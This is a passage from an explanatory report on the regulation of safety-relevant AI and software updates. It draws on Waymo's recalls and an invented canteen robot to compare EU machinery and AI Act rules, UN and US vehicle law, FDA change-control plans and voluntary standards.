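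Those are the company's own comparisons, but they have some outside support. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) says analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI also found the cars safer than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) cites federal data showing that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. Accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year because the company put more of them on the road.

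Waymo also points out that it reports and corrects its own faults. It has published its criteria for deciding whether a software release is ready. According to the filings, if problems appear after release, one committee can restrict driving or order an urgent fix, and a separate board decides on recalls. In Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, the company calls the November recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach".

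Its earlier recalls give this argument some support. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* describes a recall over at least seven low-speed crashes into gates and chains, with no reported injuries. Waymo had updated every car months before it filed that recall in May 2025. In May 2026, it recalled 3,791 cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says those cars had already received an interim remedy. Waymo did not find every problem alone, though. NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation after a news report about a car in Atlanta.

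According to Waymo's filing, the school-bus fault caused no collisions. The company adds that the sensors and software for avoiding pedestrians still worked while a car was passing a bus. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* says the 13 spring freeway entries caused no collisions or injuries. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports the same for the autumn entries.

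None of the 24 entries into those lanes led to a collision, but the sample is small. Even if the entries were independent, the 95% upper limit on the chance of a collision per entry would be about 12%. They probably weren't independent, since seven happened in one region on the same day.

The absence of collisions also applies only to these two faults. The second recall of 19 November, for cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, followed a collision. The car had followed an officer's directions before something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo had finished updating its cars for that fault on 6 November. In January, a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation, and Waymo reported that the child's injuries were minor.

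### A good average can hide a specific hazard

An average crash rate weights each situation by how often it occurs. Suppose human drivers have 10 serious crashes per 100 million miles wherever they drive. A robotaxi has 0.5 in ordinary driving but 100 in closed lanes, and closed lanes account for 1 mile in every 1,000. Its overall rate is:

0.999 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 100 = 0.6

In this invented example, the robotaxi would have 94% fewer serious crashes than human drivers overall, even though it was ten times as dangerous as a human driver in closed lanes. Without the closed-lane problem, the reduction would be 95%. A hazard can therefore be serious for road workers and hardly change the average.

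Well over half of the 170 million miles behind Waymo's average also came before the public could take freeway rides. The fleet had already passed 100 million miles in July 2025, four months before those rides began. The record is therefore direct evidence about city streets but much weaker evidence about a freeway with lanes closed.

The crash record still matters when choosing a remedy. If Waymo's figures are right, taking the whole fleet off the road could cause more injuries, because people would take some of those trips with human drivers. A freeway ban takes the cars off the roads where the hazard arises and leaves them on streets where their record is good. Austin's request was similarly narrow, applying only at times when children were using school buses.

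### What applies to other robots

A fix may remove one cause of a dangerous behaviour and leave others in place. When version 1's makers correct how P1 sets cups down, they should keep counting every cup left near a table's edge, whatever the cause. They also need the total number of cups set down, just as NHTSA needed the number of school bus encounters.

A shared software fault can affect many robots at once. If the makers installed P2 in 500 canteens and all of them then received the same new cups, hundreds of robots could start spilling tea at the same lunch. But a fleet-wide update also let Waymo correct the school-bus fault in 3,067 cars in less than two weeks. The makers could do the same only if they controlled the software in every canteen. Waymo owns all its recalled cars, but robots sold to hundreds of customers may miss an update or stay in use after a warning.

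An operating restriction can work before anyone understands the fault, if it rules out enough of the situations where the fault could occur. Keeping cars off all freeways doesn't require them to recognise a closed lane, but three more entries happened under the narrower limits of 6 November. If P2 behaved badly near crowds, the makers would do better to switch it off during lunch than to rely on R1 to recognise a crowd.

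Waymo's crash statistics have no close equivalent for most robots. Road authorities have recorded human crashes for decades, but few canteens know how often their waiters scald someone. Bus cameras, police and school districts also detected Waymo's violations, so the company could not keep them private. A canteen might have no outside observer, and its staff might wipe up a spill without reporting it.

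These cases also can't show how often updates to VLA policies will cause new faults, because Waymo didn't say in its filings whether its engineers retrained a neural network, changed a rule or did both. The two faults attracted attention because the behaviour came back, so they don't give a failure rate for software fixes in general either.

Traffic law made the school-bus problem easier to detect, because a car that passes an extended stop arm has broken a rule even if it hurts nobody. Version 1's makers would have to write such rules themselves, for example that the robot must never carry a hot drink over a seated customer. They could then count violations without waiting for someone to be scalded.

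## What do laws and standards require when the AI in a machine changes?

No federal regulator in the United States approved Waymo's updates before the company installed them. In Europe, an authority may have to approve an update to a car first, and different laws apply to a canteen robot. There are also voluntary standards, which a company must follow only if a law, a contract or a customer requires it.

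### Machinery in the European Union

The main European law for a robot like version 1 is the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). It applies from 20 January 2027, and the Machinery Directive of 2006 remains in force until then. Machines lawfully placed on the market before that date can stay there. The Regulation doesn't cover most road vehicles.

A change to a machine that is already on the market or in use is a "substantial modification" if it meets four conditions:

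- someone makes it by physical or digital means
- the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it
- it affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk
- the machine then needs either new guards or protective devices that require changes to its safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough

The last condition narrows the definition by making it depend on the remedy as well as on the increase in risk. Suppose an outside company replaces P1 with a policy that commands a dangerous tilt ten times as often. The change is a substantial modification if the robot then needs an extra tilt sensor wired into its safety controls, but not if lids on the cups are enough, even though the policy is equally dangerous in both cases.

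Whoever makes the change has to assess the risk. No authority rules on the change in advance, but the authorities that police the market can check the result later. If the modification is substantial, the person or company that made it takes on the manufacturer's duties. They must carry out a conformity assessment, the process of showing that a machine meets the legal safety requirements, and declare on their sole responsibility that the machine complies. People who modify their own machines for non-professional use are exempt.

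Importers and distributors face a lower threshold. They become the manufacturer if they modify a machine in a way that might affect its compliance, even if the change doesn't require new guards. A dealer who installed a new policy on version 1 could therefore become the machine's legal manufacturer, while a canteen that installed the same policy might not.

The definition is less clear about updates from the original manufacturer. Version 1's makers planned P2 only after they had sold the robots. On one reading, planning after the sale still counts, so none of their own updates could ever be a substantial modification. They would still have to keep the robot's declaration of conformity up to date.

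#### Safety functions that learn

Manufacturers assess most machinery themselves, but an independent organisation, called a notified body, must take part if a safety function relies on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Its assessment covers only the system that provides the safety function. P1 carries cups and has no safety function, so replacing it would not require a notified body. The makers would need one if they replaced the laser scanner with a camera system that kept learning to recognise people.

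The Machinery Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is debatable whether a detector trained once and then frozen would qualify. If it didn't, it would probably still be on a second list, which includes devices that detect people. Manufacturers can assess devices on that list themselves only if they follow harmonised standards or official specifications that cover all the relevant requirements. Harmonised standards are European standards that the EU has formally recognised for this purpose.

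One way to involve a notified body is type examination, in which it examines a design and issues a certificate. The manufacturer must then tell the notified body about any change that may affect compliance and get its approval for that change. This is the clearest case in which a manufacturer needs outside approval before releasing a change to a machine.

The Regulation allows machines to learn during use, within limits. The manufacturer's first risk assessment must cover foreseeable hazards from the intended learning and set the limits of the safety functions. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard. A self-evolving machine must also keep to its defined task and movement space. Version 1 could therefore learn a quicker route between tables, but not to let people come closer than 1.5 m before it slows down.

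The machine must also identify the software it needs for safe operation and collect evidence of any change to its installed software or configuration. A log of safety software versions must remain available for five years after each upload, and data on the decisions of software-based safety systems must remain available for one year.

These rules fit a hosted model badly. If R1 runs on its supplier's computers, it is not installed on the robot, so the supplier could replace it without leaving any record in the robot's log. However, the Regulation does require that a lost connection not create a hazard or make the machine drop what it is holding, so Version 1 would have to keep hold of the tea if it lost contact with R1.

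### The AI Act and changes planned in advance

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, also uses the term "substantial modification", but more broadly. For an AI system that the Act classifies as high-risk, it means a change that the provider did not plan for in the first conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Such a change counts whether or not it calls for new guards. *Recital 128*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk website, gives a change of operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

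A substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment, even if its current user continues to use it. For systems that continue to learn, myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4* exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation for the first assessment. A description of a specific adjustment and its limits might meet that test, but "the model will improve with use" probably wouldn't.

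Most of this no longer applies directly to robots covered by the Machinery Regulation. An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where only a few provisions apply, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. The Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

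*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, says the new arrangement is meant to spare manufacturers from doing two separate conformity assessments. It adds that how well the arrangement works will depend on what the Commission writes.

The Commission's additions must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. They don't have to reflect the article that requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. Unless the Commission adds a similar requirement, the Machinery Regulation's narrower definition of substantial modification will determine when a modified robot needs reassessment. The article on quality management does still require providers to have procedures for managing modifications.

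It is also unclear which parts of a robot would count as high-risk. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* describes guidelines, proposed by the Commission in May 2026, that would have included AI whose failure endangers people, even if its provider intended it only to improve efficiency. The guidelines could therefore have included P1. In July, lawmakers amended the definition because they thought it might be too broad. According to the amending regulation, AI intended solely for automation or convenience does not perform a safety function. P1 may therefore fall outside the new rules, while R1 could fall within them if the makers rely on it to stop the robot near people.

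The AI Act will still apply directly to high-risk AI in some other products, such as toys, from 2 August 2028. Its rules for the high-risk uses it lists separately, such as recruitment, will apply from 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by those dates generally come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. An update could therefore bring an older system under those rules.

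Where the Act applies directly, a company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system becomes its provider, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, explain known failure modes and give access for testing. The original provider has no such duty if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A model supplier whose terms exclude safety-critical use might rely on that exception.

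Version 1's makers would have to get the same help by contract. Stanford Law School recommends that companies agree in advance on notice of updates, access for testing, keeping evidence, and who can suspend operation.

### Cars: approval before release or recall afterwards

Many countries, including EU members and Japan, apply vehicle regulations agreed at the United Nations. These require a government authority to approve each type of vehicle before the manufacturer sells it. UN Regulation No. 156 extends this system to software updates.

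The manufacturer must first show an authority that it can manage updates safely, and the resulting certificate lasts for up to three years. For each update, the manufacturer then has to:

1. identify the vehicles that will receive it and check that it is compatible with their configuration
2. work out which other systems depend on the software that is changing
3. assess whether the update affects an approved system, or adds or alters functions that were not there when the authority approved the vehicle
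4. record the assessment and the software versions

If the update affects the approval, the authority must extend the approval or issue a new one before release. If it doesn't, the manufacturer can release the update based on its own assessment. When an update fails partway, the vehicle must return to the previous version or go into a safe state.

UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver's constant attention. Authorities audit the manufacturer's safety processes and test the car, and Regulation No. 156 covers updates to the system. In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed a draft of a broader regulation on automated driving, based on a safety management system, a safety case and monitoring of vehicles in use.

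American manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA doesn't approve vehicles before sale. The standards cover parts such as brakes, lights and airbags, but not whether a driverless car recognises a school bus. A software update therefore needs no federal approval, as long as the vehicle still meets the standards.

The law requires action mainly when there is evidence that something has gone wrong, as with Waymo's recalls. A manufacturer that decides its vehicles have a safety-related defect must report it to NHTSA within five working days and fix the vehicles free of charge. NHTSA can also investigate and order a recall.

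States can also require permits. California's DMV authorises a company's driverless cars for particular roads and conditions, and the company has to apply before adding more. Routine software releases don't normally need the same approval. The permit lets the DMV control where the cars drive, so it could ban Waymo from freeways before anyone had fixed the software.

The UN system might not have prevented Waymo's school-bus fault. Regulation No. 156 would have required Waymo to look for effects of its new prediction method on related functions, and an authority might have asked about priority vehicles. Approval adds a second check, but it depends heavily on the manufacturer's analysis. If Waymo's engineers had missed the update's effect on stopping for buses, they could have honestly told the authority that there was none.

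Version 1 has no American equivalent of either system. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, has no standard specifically for robots, though employers have a general duty to protect their staff from recognised serious hazards. That duty doesn't extend to customers.

### Medical devices: approving a plan for future changes

American medical-device law offers a third arrangement, in which the regulator can authorise planned changes in advance. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many devices before sale, and a manufacturer normally needs a further review if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Repeating that review is slow for software that developers want to retrain every few months. In December 2022, Congress confirmed that the FDA can authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described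 in the plan without a new application.

FDA guidance, first finalized in December 2024, divides a plan for AI software into three parts. The right-hand column shows what the makers of version 1 might write if a similar scheme existed for robots.

| Part of the plan | What the FDA expects | An invented version for the canteen robot |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Specific changes that keep the device within its intended use | Retrain P1 to set the same cups down further from the edges of the same tables |
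| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test against fixed limits and install the update | Record new demonstrations; run 50,000 test deliveries; reject the policy if the upper limit on dangerous tilts is above 1 in 420; install it between deliveries |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, and of the changes together, and how the tests control the risks | Fewer cups fall off tables, but retraining may alter how P1 carries them, so the tests cover the whole delivery |

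The manufacturer can't release an update under the plan if the update fails a test in the protocol. For a change the plan doesn't describe, the manufacturer must determine in the usual way whether a new review is needed.

A 2019 FDA discussion paper gives a hypothetical example. Software in an intensive care unit analyses heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer's plan allows the company to retrain the software to reduce false alarms, as long as it still detects real emergencies at least as well as before. A new version that meets those conditions can go into use without another review. But if the manufacturer also wants to claim that the software can predict instability 15 minutes ahead, it has to go back to the FDA, because the plan didn't include that claim.

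#### Would this work for a general-purpose robot?

This kind of plan could suit version 1 well. The robot does one task in one kind of place, and its makers can state in advance which errors would make an update unacceptable. They would have to work out how to test P2 before training it, which would also stop them from adjusting the limits to fit the results.

The tests would take longer than in the FDA's example. The manufacturer of the alarm software can run each new version on stored patient data, because the alarm doesn't affect the recorded signals. What P2's cameras record depends on how it moves, so each update would need about two months of new deliveries.

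For a robot that attempts whatever people ask, the first part of the plan is the main obstacle. "Retrain the policy to do more household tasks" describes no particular change, so nobody could write a test protocol for it. The makers could list tasks separately, with a protocol for each, and ask for a new review before adding another. Such a plan could cover better ways of carrying cups and loading dishwashers, but not the robot's first attempt at lifting a patient. Because retraining on one task can worsen performance on another, each update would still have to be tested on every listed task.

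This would make a general-purpose robot somewhat less appealing. That seems a fair trade-off where people could get hurt, and makers could still let the robot try unlisted tasks in an empty room.

### What the voluntary standards add

UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous products, including driverless cars. A company that follows it has to make a safety case for the whole product and its surroundings, but the standard doesn't set an acceptable accident rate. When the product, its use or an assumption changes, the company has to analyse the effects and update the safety case. The company also monitors indicators that would show if a claim in the safety case had become false. No American federal law requires companies to follow UL 4600, and an assessment under it is not government permission to operate.

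ISO 10218:2025, the international standard for industrial robots, has two parts. The first covers the robot as its manufacturer supplies it, and the second covers the robot application, which includes the tool, the workpiece, the task and the space around them. The 2025 edition uses the term "collaborative applications" instead of "collaborative robots" because an arm that is safe near people when fitted with a soft gripper may not be safe when fitted with a knife. Changing the tool or task therefore means revisiting the risk assessment, even if the arm stays the same. Version 1 serves customers in a canteen, so it would be closer to the scope of ISO 13482, a separate standard for service robots.

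Neither standard would fully suit a humanoid, which could fall over if an emergency stop cut its motor power. ISO 25785-1, still under development, is meant for industrial mobile robots that must actively balance. In these robots, an update to the balance software could change what happens in an emergency stop, even if the button and its wiring stay the same. Until the standard is finished, manufacturers have no agreed list of tests to repeat after such an update.

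Guidance for engineers is looser still. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the British engineering institution IET, recommends tracking versions of the AI and of the data, training tools, operating systems and third-party code. It warns that following its advice may not be enough to comply with the law.

Voluntary standards can have legal effect. Under the Machinery Regulation, if a machine follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer can use another method but must then show that it works. Harmonised standards for AI in machinery don't exist yet, so the 2026 amendment lets manufacturers rely on those written for the AI Act in the meantime.

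### A new model behind an unchanged stop

Suppose version 1 is working in a European canteen in February 2027. The supplier of R1 replaces it with R2 on the supplier's own computers, and nobody changes the stop button, the scanner or the wrist limiter. The table compares how each set of rules would treat such a change in a product it covers.

| Rules | When the change counts | Who decides first | Evidence due if it counts | Outside approval before release |
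|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | It is unplanned, raises risk and requires certain new protective measures | Whoever makes the change | Risk assessment, conformity assessment and declaration | Usually no; yes for some learned safety functions |
| EU AI Act, where it applies directly | It is outside the first assessment and affects compliance or purpose | The provider, or whoever makes the change | New conformity assessment | Only where the assessment needs a notified body |
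| UN vehicle rules | It affects an approved system | The manufacturer | Record of the assessment, and any tests the authority requires | Yes |
| US vehicle law | It breaks a federal standard or creates a safety defect | The manufacturer or NHTSA | Defect report and a remedy | No |
| US medical-device law | It could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | The manufacturer | New application, or records showing that the update followed an authorised plan | Yes, unless the plan covers it |
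| UL 4600 and ISO 10218 (voluntary) | It affects the safety case or the application's risks | The company or its assessor | Updated safety case or risk assessment | No |

None of these rules exempts a change just because the safety-rated stop is the same. Under the Machinery Regulation, emergency stop devices are a backup to other safeguards, not a substitute for them. The stop's test results would remain valid, but they don't show whether R2 puts people in danger more often or in ways the stop can't prevent.

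If R2's instructions are worded differently from R1's and P1 starts putting cups on the edges of tables, the makers might fix this by translating R2's instructions into R1's wording. The robot would need no new protective device, so the change would not be a substantial modification, even if someone had been scalded before the fix. If the robot needed a new sensor connected to its safety controls, the change probably would be a substantial modification.

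The supplier might then become the robot's legal manufacturer, since it made the change. It could argue that version 1's makers had foreseen new models when they chose a hosted one. The makers can reduce this uncertainty by naming the permitted models in the robot's instructions and stating which tests a replacement must pass. They should also prevent the robot from starting work if the supplier's computers report a different version.

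The canteen has its own duties as an employer. Under the EU's 2009 directive on work equipment, a competent person must inspect equipment after events that could make it unsafe, such as modification work. But the canteen can't arrange an inspection if nobody tells it that the supplier has replaced R1.
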